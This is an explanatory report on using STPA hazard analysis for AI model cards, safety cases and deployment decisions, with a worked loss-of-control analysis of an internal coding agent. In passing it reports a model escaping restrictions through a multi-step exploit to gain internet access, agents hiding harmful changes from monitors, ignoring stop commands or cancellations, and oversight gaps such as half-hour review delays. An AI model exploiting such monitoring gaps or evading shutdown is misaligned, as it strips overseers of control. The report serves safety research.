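# Using STPA hazard analysis in AI model cards, safety cases and deployment decisions

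## What STPA produces and what the governance documents are for

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that works out how a system could cause harm before it does. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers (people, organisations, software) that send commands and receive feedback, then looks for ways those commands could lead to harm. Engineers have applied STPA to aircraft, trains and hospital computing, and the usual guide is a handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Its use on AI is recent. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies it to a sepsis warning tool, an insulin-dosing algorithm and text-to-image generators. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a coding agent working inside an AI company.

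AI developers account for their systems by other means. They publish model cards and system cards, and some have taken an interest in safety cases. Someone also has to decide whether to deploy a system. Whether STPA results could inform those documents and decisions depends on what an STPA produces and what each document is for.

### Harm without a broken part

Older methods of hazard analysis start from the parts of a system. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the components, consider how each might fail and estimate how likely each failure is. In fault tree analysis, they trace an accident back through a chain of such failures. Both methods suit machinery whose parts wear out at known rates and behave the same on the test bench as in the finished machine. Those assumptions do not hold for software, which runs as written even in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

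Leveson and Thomas illustrate the point with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Software controlled the engines that slowed the spacecraft's descent, and it had to shut them down when sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. The same sensors gave a false signal whenever the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage of the flight. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. So the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface, even though no sensor, engine or processor had failed.

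A more everyday example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries carried the cars with their engines off, the devices worked as designed and disabled them. The cars could not leave the ferries until enough tow trucks had arrived to tow them off.

STPA is based on a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which was developed from cases like these. In this model, safety is an emergent property of the whole system. It arises from how the parts interact, so nobody can establish it by testing the parts one at a time. An accident is a failure of control, meaning that something or someone should have kept the system within safe limits and did not. Broken parts are one of many reasons control can fail.

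How much better STPA works in practice is less clear. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts who compared it with older techniques found every accident scenario those techniques found and many more, at lower cost. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and the evidence they cite includes presentations at STPA workshops. MIT's list of STPA publications includes a July 2024 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration and Thomas, for which experts from American, European and Brazilian agencies and the International Civil Aviation Organization tried the method on real systems. They identified both benefits and limitations. This report is not fully independent either, because Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson.

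### The four steps, worked through one example

The example comes from Carlucci and colleagues, who analysed a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and uses one internally as a coding agent. The agent writes and runs code and can change the company's own codebase, perhaps even the systems that train and test AI models. The company is a composite based on what developers have published and on current law, and Carlucci and colleagues warn against reading their results as claims about any real firm. They assumed it had sensible safeguards: automated monitoring of the agent's sessions, human review before code enters the shared codebase, and restrictions on what at least some agents can do. They were concerned with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably constrain, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent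 serious harm. STPA was one of three methods they used; the other two dealt with gaps in published safety frameworks and with the drift of controls in daily use.

An STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as a death, a crash, a leaked secret or a ruined reputation. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including the loss of intellectual property (L-1) and of regulatory compliance (L-5). The example followed here is L-6, the loss of human agency or control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. All six are losses to the developer. The analysis excludes harm to society at large because society is treated as a higher-level stakeholder with its own losses. This keeps the work tractable, but members of the public who read a safety document may well care most about the harms left out of the analysis.

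The next step is to identify hazards. A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to a loss. This is narrower than everyday usage, because the designers must have some control over the state and never want it to occur. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. The wind and the nearness of a city also affect how many people a release would harm, but the plant's engineers control neither. An aeroplane in flight could crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because aeroplanes are meant to fly. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to stop at about seven to ten hazards. Carlucci and colleagues list eight, of which H-4 is the state in which the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or degree of autonomy.

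Inverting each hazard gives a system constraint, a condition the system must meet. H-4 becomes SC-4a, which requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. SC-4b covers the case where prevention fails and the model outgrows its safeguards. The system must then detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or confine the model to what the existing ones can cover. Neither constraint prescribes a technique. Leveson and Thomas recommend this because an analyst who picks a solution so early may overlook a better one.

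The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. Commands run downwards, feedback runs upwards, and controllers with more authority are placed higher. Each controller has a way of deciding what to do (its control algorithm) and a picture of the thing it controls (its process model), which may be out of date or wrong. Drawing a command does not imply that it arrives or is obeyed. Carlucci and colleagues draw three controllers: a safety and security oversight function, the company's software engineers, and the coding agent itself, with the codebase at the bottom. The engineers can stop an instance of the agent (one running copy of it), instruct it by chat or change its permissions. The oversight function can also stop an instance, or replace the agent's output with that of a more trusted model. The agent writes code and executes shell commands. Carlucci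 and colleagues deliberately kept the structure this coarse, combining code review, access control and much else into a few loops, because a full operational model would have been too dense to work with.

In the third step the analyst takes each command and works out when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- the controller does not give the command, and that leads to a hazard;
- the controller gives it, and that leads to a hazard;
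- the command comes too early, too late or out of order;
- the command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete. The last applies only to commands that have a duration, and Carlucci and colleagues leave it blank for all seven commands in their structure.

The result is a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs), each of which is unsafe because of its context. A brake command, for example, is generally safe but dangerous during a normal take-off. A complete entry therefore names the controller, the command, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. UCA-4.3a, paraphrased, is that the oversight function commands an instance to stop too late, after the AI has already produced dangerous or harmful output. UCA-4.1 covers a stop command that is never given, and UCA-4.2 covers one given to an agent that is working normally.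 Leveson and Thomas state explicitly that STPA is a worst-case method. An entry therefore stays on the list even if another safeguard might catch the error, since that safeguard may fail.

Inverting an unsafe control action also gives a constraint on a particular controller. Carlucci and colleagues do not list these constraints. Inverting UCA-4.3a gives something like "oversight must stop the instance before harmful output appears", which does not specify how long oversight has. In the handbook's braking example, the entry for late braking has a placeholder for a number of seconds, which the engineers fill in as the design matures, but UCA-4.3a has no such placeholder.

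The fourth step accounts for how all this could come about. A loss scenario sets out the causal factors that lead to an unsafe control action or directly to a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues sort theirs into four classes that they take from Thomas:

- the controller has correct feedback and still acts unsafely;
- the controller acts unsafely because the feedback is wrong or late;
- the controller gives the right command, but it does not get through;
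- the right command gets through, but the controlled process does not respond as it should.

Four of their generalised loss scenarios (GLS) lead to UCA-4.3a. In GLS-3 (procedural delay), the oversight staff see what they need to do, but the organisation's decision procedure takes so long that the command no longer helps. In GLS-11 (feedback missing or delayed), the warning exists at its source but waits in a queue or is lost on the way. In another, a warning is buried in routine data. In the last, automated pipelines have already picked up a harmful output by the time the stop command arrives.

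Delays like the one in GLS-11 occur in practice. OpenAI reports that review of its internal coding agents happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, in an account that is one of the public sources for the composite company. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, so the command can come too late even when the whole pipeline works as designed.

These scenario types came about with help from a language model. It generated about 250 specific scenarios, which Carlucci and colleagues checked, and a separate instance of the model then grouped them into broader types, 35 in the published table. They describe the result as a set of candidates rather than a complete list. The chain for the example looks like this:

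| Step | Output | Identifier | In the coding-agent example | Traces to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss | L-6 | People lose agency or control over the company's infrastructure or codebase | – |
| 1 | Hazard | H-4 | Safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capability or autonomy | L-6 |
| 1 | System constraint | SC-4a | Safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's capability and autonomy at all times | H-4 |
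| 1 | System constraint | SC-4b | If they fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or confine the model | H-4 |
| 2 | Control structure | – | Oversight function, software engineers and coding agent, with the codebase as the thing they control | – |
| 3 | Unsafe control action | UCA-4.3a | Oversight stops an instance too late, after harmful output | H-4 |
| 4 | Loss scenario | GLS-3 | Procedural delay: the decision procedure takes too long | UCA-4.3a |
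| 4 | Loss scenario | GLS-11 | Feedback missing or delayed: the warning does not arrive in time | UCA-4.3a |

The right-hand column provides what engineers call traceability. A reader can start from GLS-11 and follow the links up to the loss that makes it matter, or start from L-6 and follow them down. The links are judgements, though, and not entirely settled. Carlucci and colleagues link UCA-4.3a only to H-4 in their main text, but the full table in their appendix also links it to H-1 (the agent has more permissions than its task needs) and H-2 (AI output goes in without effective independent checks). H-4 leads to two losses in the text and to all six in the appendix. Neither version links UCA-4.3a to H-6, the state in which the agent works faster than oversight can detect and intervene, although H-6 looks like the closest fit for a stop command that comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues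 say that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly arrive at different structures and hazards.

### What the governance documents are for

A model card is a published document that describes one AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card covers the same things for a whole AI system. Rismani and colleagues attribute this newer kind of card to the fact that many current products combine several models with other software, so describing one model would leave out much of what determines how the product performs. Developers write both kinds of card, and customers, regulators, journalists and outside researchers read them. Carlucci and colleagues built their composite company partly from system cards. From Anthropic's April 2026 card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, they took recorded cases of the model getting round its restrictions,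 including a multi-step exploit that gained it internet access. Readers use a card to learn what a system is and what its developer found when testing it. A card may include a worrying result and leave readers to judge how much it matters.

In a safety case the developer has to make that judgement and defend it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It consists of objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case does not hold. The developer writes it ahead of a major decision, and an internal or external reviewer examines it. It then goes to the decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator, who want a reason to believe that the system is safe enough for that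 use. They presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a present-day system, with the objective of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. They do not claim that the sketch would suffice for a real system. A safety case covers a single system, whereas a safety framework is the company-wide policy in which a developer sets capability thresholds (levels of model ability at which it has committed to specific protective measures). The case is also meant partly to justify that policy.

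Buhl and colleagues use "deployment" to mean releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. The degree of access varies, from an interface that the company controls to published weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that anyone can run. A deployment decision settles whether a system goes into use, for whom and within what limits. Later choices to restrict or withdraw the system are also deployment decisions. Executives or a board usually make these decisions, or a regulator in licensed industries. For internal use, Carlucci and colleagues found in the published material an executive-level safety officer who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit is complete, but no named person with the power to pull a model back. The record of a decision may be no longer than a paragraph of minutes. It is read by the staff who must act on it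 and, if things go badly, by people who want to know who agreed to what. The decision-makers must choose whether to go ahead now on the proposed terms, and waiting also has consequences.

### Why the results do not simply carry over

An STPA produces a set of linked lists about a system. At the end of their tutorial, Leveson and Thomas name only engineering uses for these lists, such as shaping the architecture, writing requirements, planning tests and choosing early indicators of rising risk. The uses they name do not include informing the public, arguing for acceptance or deciding on release.

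A card describes a model or a product, but most of the chain in the table is about neither. UCA-4.3a, for example, is about how quickly a team of people reacts. To include it in a card, the developer would have to accept that its own oversight belongs there, and then decide how much to tell outsiders, some of them hostile, about where that oversight is slow.

Every claim in a safety case has to support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, whereas an STPA starts from unacceptable outcomes and identifies the many ways they could happen. Listing thirty-five types of loss scenario does not show that the developer has prevented any of them or that the list is complete, and a worst-case method yields no probability to compare with a target like one in ten million. Safety cases have also drawn criticism from the STPA side. Buhl and colleagues count Leveson among the critics who think safety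 cases can give false assurance, and the handbook includes a complaint about projects that discover a flaw too late to fix it and then put their effort into arguing that it needs no fix.

A deployment decision requires some sense of which results matter more. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they trace to, but that hardly helps in the coding-agent example, because seven of the eight hazards lead to L-6. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because data on the frequency and severity of incidents is not public, and invented estimates would have looked more reliable than they were. They leave the ranking to whoever repeats the analysis inside a real company. A board that had only the table would know that safeguards must match the model's capability at all times, but it would still have to decide whether a half-hour delay before anyone reviews the agent's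 actions is reason enough to keep the agent switched off.

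## The links proposed so far

A few researchers have proposed ways to use STPA results in AI governance. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, proposed the most links, matching STPA with the processes that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks. Others have described narrower links, such as between a harm and the people who could reduce it, or between a hazard and a test. Some of them tried their ideas on a real or planned system.

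### Mylius's two tables

Mylius lists fourteen governance processes that STPA results could inform, and fourteen that could supply STPA with material. Thirteen processes are on both lists. These are the pairs that matter most here, in paraphrase:

| Governance process | What STPA could contribute | What STPA could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling (working out how serious harm could come about, and through whom) | Consequences of loss scenarios, to update the threat models | Threat scenarios that set the scope of the analysis |
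| Model evaluation | Requirements for tests, where control depends on a limit to the model's capability | Test results, for the controllers' process models |
| Capability thresholds | Places that need a threshold, because an unsafe control action depends on a capability | Thresholds that help to identify unsafe control actions |
| Deployment and security mitigations | Causal factors for the mitigations to address | Control actions, and content for process models |
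| Safety cases | Loss scenarios for checking the case's coverage, and support for its claims | – |
| Emergency procedures | Unsafe control actions that call for a procedure | Control actions |
| Ongoing monitoring | Gaps in feedback that monitoring could fill | A feedback channel |
| Conditions for safe deployment | Constraints to cross-check against the conditions | Material for defining losses and hazards |
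| External scrutiny | Needs for extra feedback that outsiders could meet | Outsiders' requests (as control actions) and the replies (as feedback) |
| Internal processes, roles and resources | Unsafe control actions that call for changes in the organisation | The hierarchy of the control structure |
| Incident reporting | – | Evidence for or against the causal paths in the analysis |

Mylius writes that each of these interactions "would be worthy of further investigation", so that developers could weigh the costs against the benefits. He has not tried them out.

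The coding agent from the previous section shows how one of these pairs might work. Constraint SC-4a requires safeguards to match or exceed the agent's capability. To meet it, the oversight staff need to know how capable the agent is, for example whether it can hide a harmful change from the monitors. Testers can measure this, and their result then goes into the staff's process model, which is their picture of the agent. If the company later gives the agent new tools and nobody repeats the test, the process model is out of date and the analyst has a new loss scenario to add. Mylius's table gives the testers a question to investigate, but he does not say what result would be bad enough to act on, who should repeat the test or where they should record it.

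Mylius proposes that analysts use a developer's thresholds to identify unsafe control actions, and also use unsafe control actions to find where the developer needs thresholds. The order could matter, because a team that starts from its existing thresholds may find only the dangers those thresholds already cover.

Mylius sees a use for a narrow analysis. The thresholds in safety frameworks are aimed at specific, very damaging threats, so if threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, he would have analysts concentrate on those instead of attempting full coverage. STPA would then take less work and be easier to fit into current frameworks. But this gives up part of the reason for adopting STPA, since he also argues that unsystematic methods can miss significant risks. A narrow analysis could still find unexpected causes of a known hazard, but it is much less likely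 to find a hazard that nobody had listed.

The proposals cover model cards, safety cases and deployment decisions unevenly. Neither table has a row for model cards or system cards, and the closest is external scrutiny. For deployment decisions, Mylius proposes only cross-checking STPA's constraints against the conditions the developer has already set. This would reveal gaps in either list, but it would not show whether the system meets the conditions. For safety cases, he also gives a pattern for building one from STPA results. Nine of his fourteen descriptions of what STPA could contribute use the word "inform", which leaves unclear whether the person in charge must act on a finding, answer it or merely read it.

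He also suggests uses outside the tables. The control structure diagram could help decision-makers who do not know a system well, especially when an incident forces a quick decision. He supports this with Endsley's 1995 work on situation awareness, which explains why a shared picture helps people make decisions but does not test STPA diagrams. Governments could also use companies' loss scenarios to write response plans and run exercises, if companies agreed to share them.

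Mylius answers the obvious objection, that STPA takes too much work, with a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. According to the published account, doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that a small team can finish a useful STPA, but the pilot examined the reliability of services rather than an AI model, and Thomas, one of STPA's developers, co-wrote the account. The pilot also provides little evidence of how much work it would take to keep a safety case or a set of thresholds consistent with an analysis.

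### From a harm to someone who can reduce it

Rismani and colleagues focus more on who is responsible for what. Their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), adapts STPA for machine learning. They developed it through three case studies. The lead author carried out the analyses, with much more inside information about some cases than others.

The first case was a Dutch tool that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in preterm infants. The lead author held a preliminary meeting with the development side and relied mainly on a peer-reviewed paper. For the second, a Canadian project on automated insulin dosing, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the third, on artists who use text-to-image models for storyboarding, she held eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen participants. The third case does not concern a particular product, so its findings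 describe how such tools tend to be made and used.

The case studies led to several changes to STPA. The losses include harms that a conventional safety analysis might leave out, such as patients' loss of privacy or artists' loss of creativity. A component's role can also change. The sepsis tool is advisory if doctors are free to ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. PHASE also adds a class of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

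Rismani and colleagues claim that the method lets analysts do four things: find hazards that arise between parts of a system, take account of social causes and social harms, trace a harm to whoever can reduce it, and track new hazards as the system changes. The third, which they call an accountability chain, is the most relevant to governance.

If the sepsis tool contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the analyst traces the loss scenario back through the control structure to find where control was inadequate. Perhaps the training data lacked something found in the real setting, and the data and model teams had no feedback between them that would have revealed the gap. Perhaps the data was fine but the model was poorly trained, or the doctor did not understand the alert. These causes involve different people, and more than one can apply at once. If the doctor misunderstood the alert, the model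 could still score well on an accuracy test of the model alone.

In the text-to-image case, the analysis led to a possible remedy. A responsible AI analyst (someone a company employs to look out for social and ethical harms) gave safety requirements for datasets to product managers, who passed them to data scientists. The diagram showed no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need an approval step for data quality. The company could assign that step to someone.

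The chain shows who is in a position to act, but it does not give them the means to do so. Rismani and colleagues describe a scenario in which the responsible AI analyst has too little time to review a dataset before launch. Naming that analyst as responsible would not help much unless someone could also delay the launch. The evidence for the four benefits is also limited, since it consists of the researchers' reflections on their own analyses. They tried PHASE with students on a graduate course and used the feedback to improve the guideline, but they do not report any organisation changing anyone's responsibilities because of it.

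### Narrower links to requirements, tests and prompts

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, contains an early mention of STPA in this context. Mylius cites it as a proposal to use STPA, but it refers to the method in only one sentence, where Khlaaf lists STPA and safety cases, without connecting them, as further techniques needed to analyse emergent behaviour.

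Khlaaf's own proposal starts from the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Assessors would treat each application of a general-purpose model separately and record its hazards in a template, along with details such as the users and the assets at stake. They would score each hazard for probability and severity, following the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, then add mitigations and recalculate the score until no undesirable risk remained. This is closer to a rule for deployment than anything in Mylius's tables, but it needs probabilities. Khlaaf says that estimating the likelihood of a hazard is outside the scope of her report and that determining failure probabilities for AI systems is an open problem.

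The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, has gone further with STPA itself. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, analysed an in-house system that reads managers' end-of-week reports. One language model picks out negative passages and another looks for similar ones across customers. Staff then review the matches as possible risks to the wider space enterprise.

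For each hazard, Crombie and Byrne wrote a constraint and identified something that could enforce it. If the hazard is too many false alarms, the constraint is a requirement on the false positive rate, enforced by criteria that the model has to meet before tuning can end. If the hazard is managers leaving bad news out of their reports, the enforcement is guidance from the chief engineer's office telling them to include it. The analysis covered thirteen control structures and produced 69 loss scenarios involving unsafe control actions, 86 other loss scenarios and more than 100 mitigations. The breakdown of the 69 by cause adds up to 83, perhaps because some scenarios are counted under more than one cause.

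Crombie and Byrne then identify where STPA could contribute to two sets of company guidance. In the Trusted AI Framework, it would help staff identify risks, set requirements, guide development and decide what to monitor. In the Mission Assurance Guidelines for AI-enabled systems, it would help with reliability, resistance to attack and the handling of faults. They conclude that the analysis "proved" STPA's usefulness for both, although they describe only one analysis of an in-house system, an early analysis of a conceptual image-processing system, and a plan to offer help with real systems. This is good evidence that STPA can generate requirements, but it does not show that the guidance requires anyone to use STPA.

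Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, worked through a link between STPA and model evaluation more than a year before Mylius proposed one. Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, analysed a language model that answers questions about military planning orders. He listed seventeen unsafe control actions, such as retrieving irrelevant records or giving a false answer, and marked in a grid which classes of published metrics were relevant to each. Some classes were irrelevant to the losses he wanted to prevent. As of January 2024, he found no help in the research literature on language models for security problems, such as giving access to unauthorised people. A developer could use a similar grid to see which hazards its tests leave out, although a relevant metric may still be a poor measure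 of the hazard.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of AI-related causes of loss of control, which analysts can use as prompts when they look for loss scenarios in STPA. One entry describes an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended, so that it obeys a stop command only when doing so does not interfere with its goals. The paper arranges the table in two ways, so that safety staff can look up the possible causes of a hazard and people who design regulation can look up what a characteristic of AI might lead to.

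The table covers one simple arrangement, in which human controllers operate a system that contains AI, and excludes the management and regulation above them. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say their framework does not address whether more capable systems should be trained or deployed, but elsewhere they suggest that modelling a system could help its designers see that they cannot control it and should not build it. That would be a kind of deployment decision, although they give no test for when a system is uncontrollable.

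STPA can also draw on public documentation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) combines the method with contributions from people who know the system and with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that government bodies use. It takes account of caseworkers, citizens and ombudsmen who want to understand why a decision was made. Outside analysts could start drawing the control structure from a register or a system card, but they would need other sources for any controls the publisher left out.

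### What the proposals leave unspecified

Anyone putting one of these links into practice would need a rule for turning an STPA result into the new item, an owner who does this or is accountable for it, a format for recording the item, and a trigger for repeating the work when something changes. They would also want to know whether anyone had tried the link.

| Proposed link | Rule | Owner | Format | Trigger for updating | Trial |
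|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints to model evaluations (Mylius) | None | None | None | None | None |
| Unsafe control actions to capability thresholds (Mylius) | None | None | None | None | None |
| Unsafe control actions to emergency procedures (Mylius) | None | None | None | None | None |
| Constraints to deployment conditions (Mylius) | Check for consistency | None | None | None | None |
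| Loss scenarios to safety cases (Mylius) | A pattern of claims | None | Diagram of claims and evidence | A change to the system, or an incident that undermines an assumption | Generic illustration |
| Loss scenarios to responsible people (Rismani and colleagues) | Trace back to the inadequate control | Whoever exercises that control | Control diagrams and templates | A change in the control structure | Three case studies, plus a student pilot of the guideline |
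| Causal factors to loss scenarios (Barrett and colleagues) | Find the matching control loop and use the entries as prompts | The safety practitioner | Table of causes | None | One hypothetical example |
| Hazards to development requirements (Crombie and Byrne) | Write a constraint and find something to enforce it | Named for some constraints | Table of hazards, constraints and enforcement | None for the table itself | One in-house system |
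| Unsafe control actions to metrics (Schulker) | Mark each class of metric as relevant or not | None | Grid | None | One worked example |

The more complete rows mostly concern engineering work or the analysis itself. No one in these works puts an STPA result into a published card, defends a safety case with one before a reviewer, or uses one to decide whether to release a model.

Combining the proposals would fill some of the gaps. In UCA-4.3a, for example, oversight stops the coding agent too late. Crombie and Byrne's method would turn this into a limit on how long a stop may take, with a way to enforce it. An accountability chain would show whether the delay lies with the monitoring system, the oversight staff or the executives above them. Schulker's grid would show whether the company has any measure of the delay. The company would then have a requirement, someone accountable for it and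 perhaps a test, but none of the proposals would help it choose the time limit.

### Whether developers use STPA

Mylius examined safety frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The developers mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. He cites versions from 2024 and 2025, so his finding does not cover later revisions. A web search up to October 2026 found no developer's system card, risk report or safety framework that mentions STPA, but this is weak evidence because a single search could easily miss a sentence in a long document.

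More recent work suggests that the wider gap remains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that safety practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it. Carlucci and colleagues found that published frameworks can leave outsiders unable to verify who is responsible for what, or whether feedback reaches the people responsible. A developer could therefore be using STPA internally without outsiders being able to tell. Google's pilot shows that at least one frontier AI developer has used STPA on its other systems.

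Mylius asks developers to state in their frameworks which hazard analysis method they use, which would take little effort. For companies without a structured method, he recommends a pilot in which one or two people use STPA to analyse a single threat model, compare the results with what existing techniques found, and track the cost. This would show whether STPA finds hazards the company had missed, but not whether those findings change what it publishes or approves. For that, Mylius calls for worked examples of each link between STPA and existing governance processes.

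## Model and system cards: what to publish from a hazard analysis

In STPA, a hazard belongs to a system, here the model together with the people, software and rules around it. A model card leaves most of that out, and even a system card often comes from a company that does not run the setting where the harm would happen. The STPA results a developer can state therefore depend on how much it knows about whoever will use the model.

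### A known system and an unknown one

The sepsis warning tool for preterm infants is the easier case. A Dutch hospital was developing it for doctors to use, so Rismani and colleagues could follow it from data collection to the ward. One hazard they found is a doctor misdiagnosing an infant, which the accuracy figures in a model card would not show. A late diagnosis gives the infection time to progress, and a false alarm may lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics early, which has side effects.

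The hospital can put this hazard in a card because it knows who receives alerts, and it decides whether doctors have to follow them. It should also disclose that the tool was running in shadow mode at the time of the analysis, making predictions that doctors did not use, so the analysis of the ward rests on simulated use.

A general-purpose model is harder. When Rismani and colleagues analysed text-to-image platforms, they found that a boundary drawn around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They drew it around a single output instead, a storyboard that an artist makes and publishes. Within that boundary, people control the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every use. Suppose a hospital builds its own sepsis assistant on a language model it rents from an AI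 company. The AI company does not know whether doctors must follow the assistant, whether it sees complete records, or who would notice a wrong answer. It can still contribute part of the analysis:

| STPA output | What the model's developer can state | What only the deployer can state |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | The harms it analysed and those it left out | What patients, staff and others stand to lose in this setting |
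| Hazards | Model behaviour that could contribute, such as confident false answers | The dangerous state itself, such as a doctor relying on a false answer |
| System constraints | Conditions for safe use, such as a check by someone able to reject the output | Who carries out the check, and with what information |
| Control structure | Its own controls, such as filters, access limits and model updates | Who has authority locally, and whether staff must follow the output |
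| Loss scenarios | Known unsafe uses, and changes in behaviour between versions | Local causes, such as missing records or too few staff |

The conditions for safe use need the most care. They start as assumptions the developer made when it analysed or tested the model, and they become constraints on deployers only if the developer communicates them and deployers can meet them. A condition such as "A qualified person must check every answer" is of little use if that person has no other source to check against, and a developer could fill a card with such conditions mainly to shift the blame. For each condition, the card could therefore list the information a deployer needs to meet it and where to get that information. If only the developer has the information, the developer has found a gap in its feedback to customers.

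### What each field could take from STPA

In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat sort the contents of system cards into four categories: an overview with intended uses, details of the model and data, evaluation results, and limitations and known biases. They reviewed what several large developers publish and found that most cards concentrate on the model and leave out much of what surrounds it, such as access rules for connected databases, stored copies of earlier prompts, and logging. Few cards keep a running record of failures and fixes. The table below uses their four categories and adds rows for safeguards and history, with the coding agent as the example.

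| Card field | STPA output that bears on it | What it would add or correct for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overview and intended use | Losses, system boundary, control structure | Who can stop the agent or change its permissions, and which tasks the company has validated it for (SC-5a) |
| Model and data details | Hazards concerning data and tests | Any training data, tests or monitoring tools that the model itself helped to produce (H-7) |
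| Evaluation results | System constraints, each matched to a test | How quickly oversight can intervene (SC-6a), which no test of the model alone can measure |
| Limitations and known biases | Unsafe control actions | "May go on writing code after an engineer has cancelled the task" (UCA-6.3b) in place of "may not follow instructions" |
| Safeguards | System constraints and the controllers that enforce them | Who writes the list of commands the agent may run, as well as the software that enforces it |
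| Version and incident history | Loss scenarios that have occurred | Which safeguards the company rechecked when it replaced the model |

A hazard analysis would probably improve the limitations field of a model card most. Developers usually describe limitations as general tendencies, whereas an unsafe control action has to include the circumstances that make it unsafe. An engineer who reads that the agent may keep working after a task is cancelled knows to check that it has stopped.

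Evaluation results are harder to publish. Constraint SC-6a requires oversight to detect and intervene in less time than the agent's "operational velocity" allows, but this compares a delay with a speed. To publish a result, the company would have to turn the constraint into a time limit and then measure its own staff and software against it. Some constraints would also have no matching test. A developer should list those too, because readers may otherwise assume that a long list of scores covers every constraint.

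Some STPA results are unlikely to appear in a public card. In GLS-4, one of the loss scenario types Carlucci and colleagues list, a controller knows the safe action but would face organisational or personal consequences for taking it. For the coding agent, that might mean an oversight officer who hesitates to stop a popular tool during a product launch. Few companies would publish that about their own staff, although it could matter more than anything in the evaluation section.

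### What developers' published frameworks leave out

Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in what developers already publish. They used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that Fleming developed in a 2015 MIT thesis for systems that exist only as a concept. STECA analyzes a concept of operations, a document that sets out who the controllers are, what they may do and what feedback they get. AI companies do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their composite company from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, together with system cards, risk reports and enacted law.

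They then made two passes. In the first, they modelled the control structure that these sources describe and derived the requirements it would have to meet to be coherent. They labelled each element as stated explicitly, stated implicitly or absent. They did not fill in missing governance arrangements, but they did assume practices so common in the industry that nobody would take their omission to mean they were absent. In the second pass, they checked the requirements against other evidence, such as research on how monitoring performs, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each requirement evidenced, violated or unknown.

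The first pass produced a model with fifteen controllers and 21 rows, each row giving a controller, its action, the thing it controls and its feedback. It also produced about 50 points on which the published account was incomplete or inconsistent. The sources describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, so the points there mostly concern whether a control is fast or extensive enough. They contain much less about who makes and maintains the rules. Carlucci and colleagues describe three main gaps:

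- Four control actions have no named owner. They are maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, and reporting incidents to the regulator.
- Four enforcement mechanisms have no named author for the rules they apply. They are access control, the list of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxing (running the agent in a restricted environment). Code reviewers check individual changes, so nobody in the published account is placed to notice a gradual loosening of the rules.
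- An executive-level safety officer can widen deployment by authorising temporary use before a full audit, but no one has a matching power to narrow it.

The last gap concerns only models already in use, because another row of the same table assigns scaling decisions to the safety officer, including authorising or restricting the scope of deployment. The table also lists no feedback for either of the officer's powers, so outsiders cannot tell what information the officer has when deciding.

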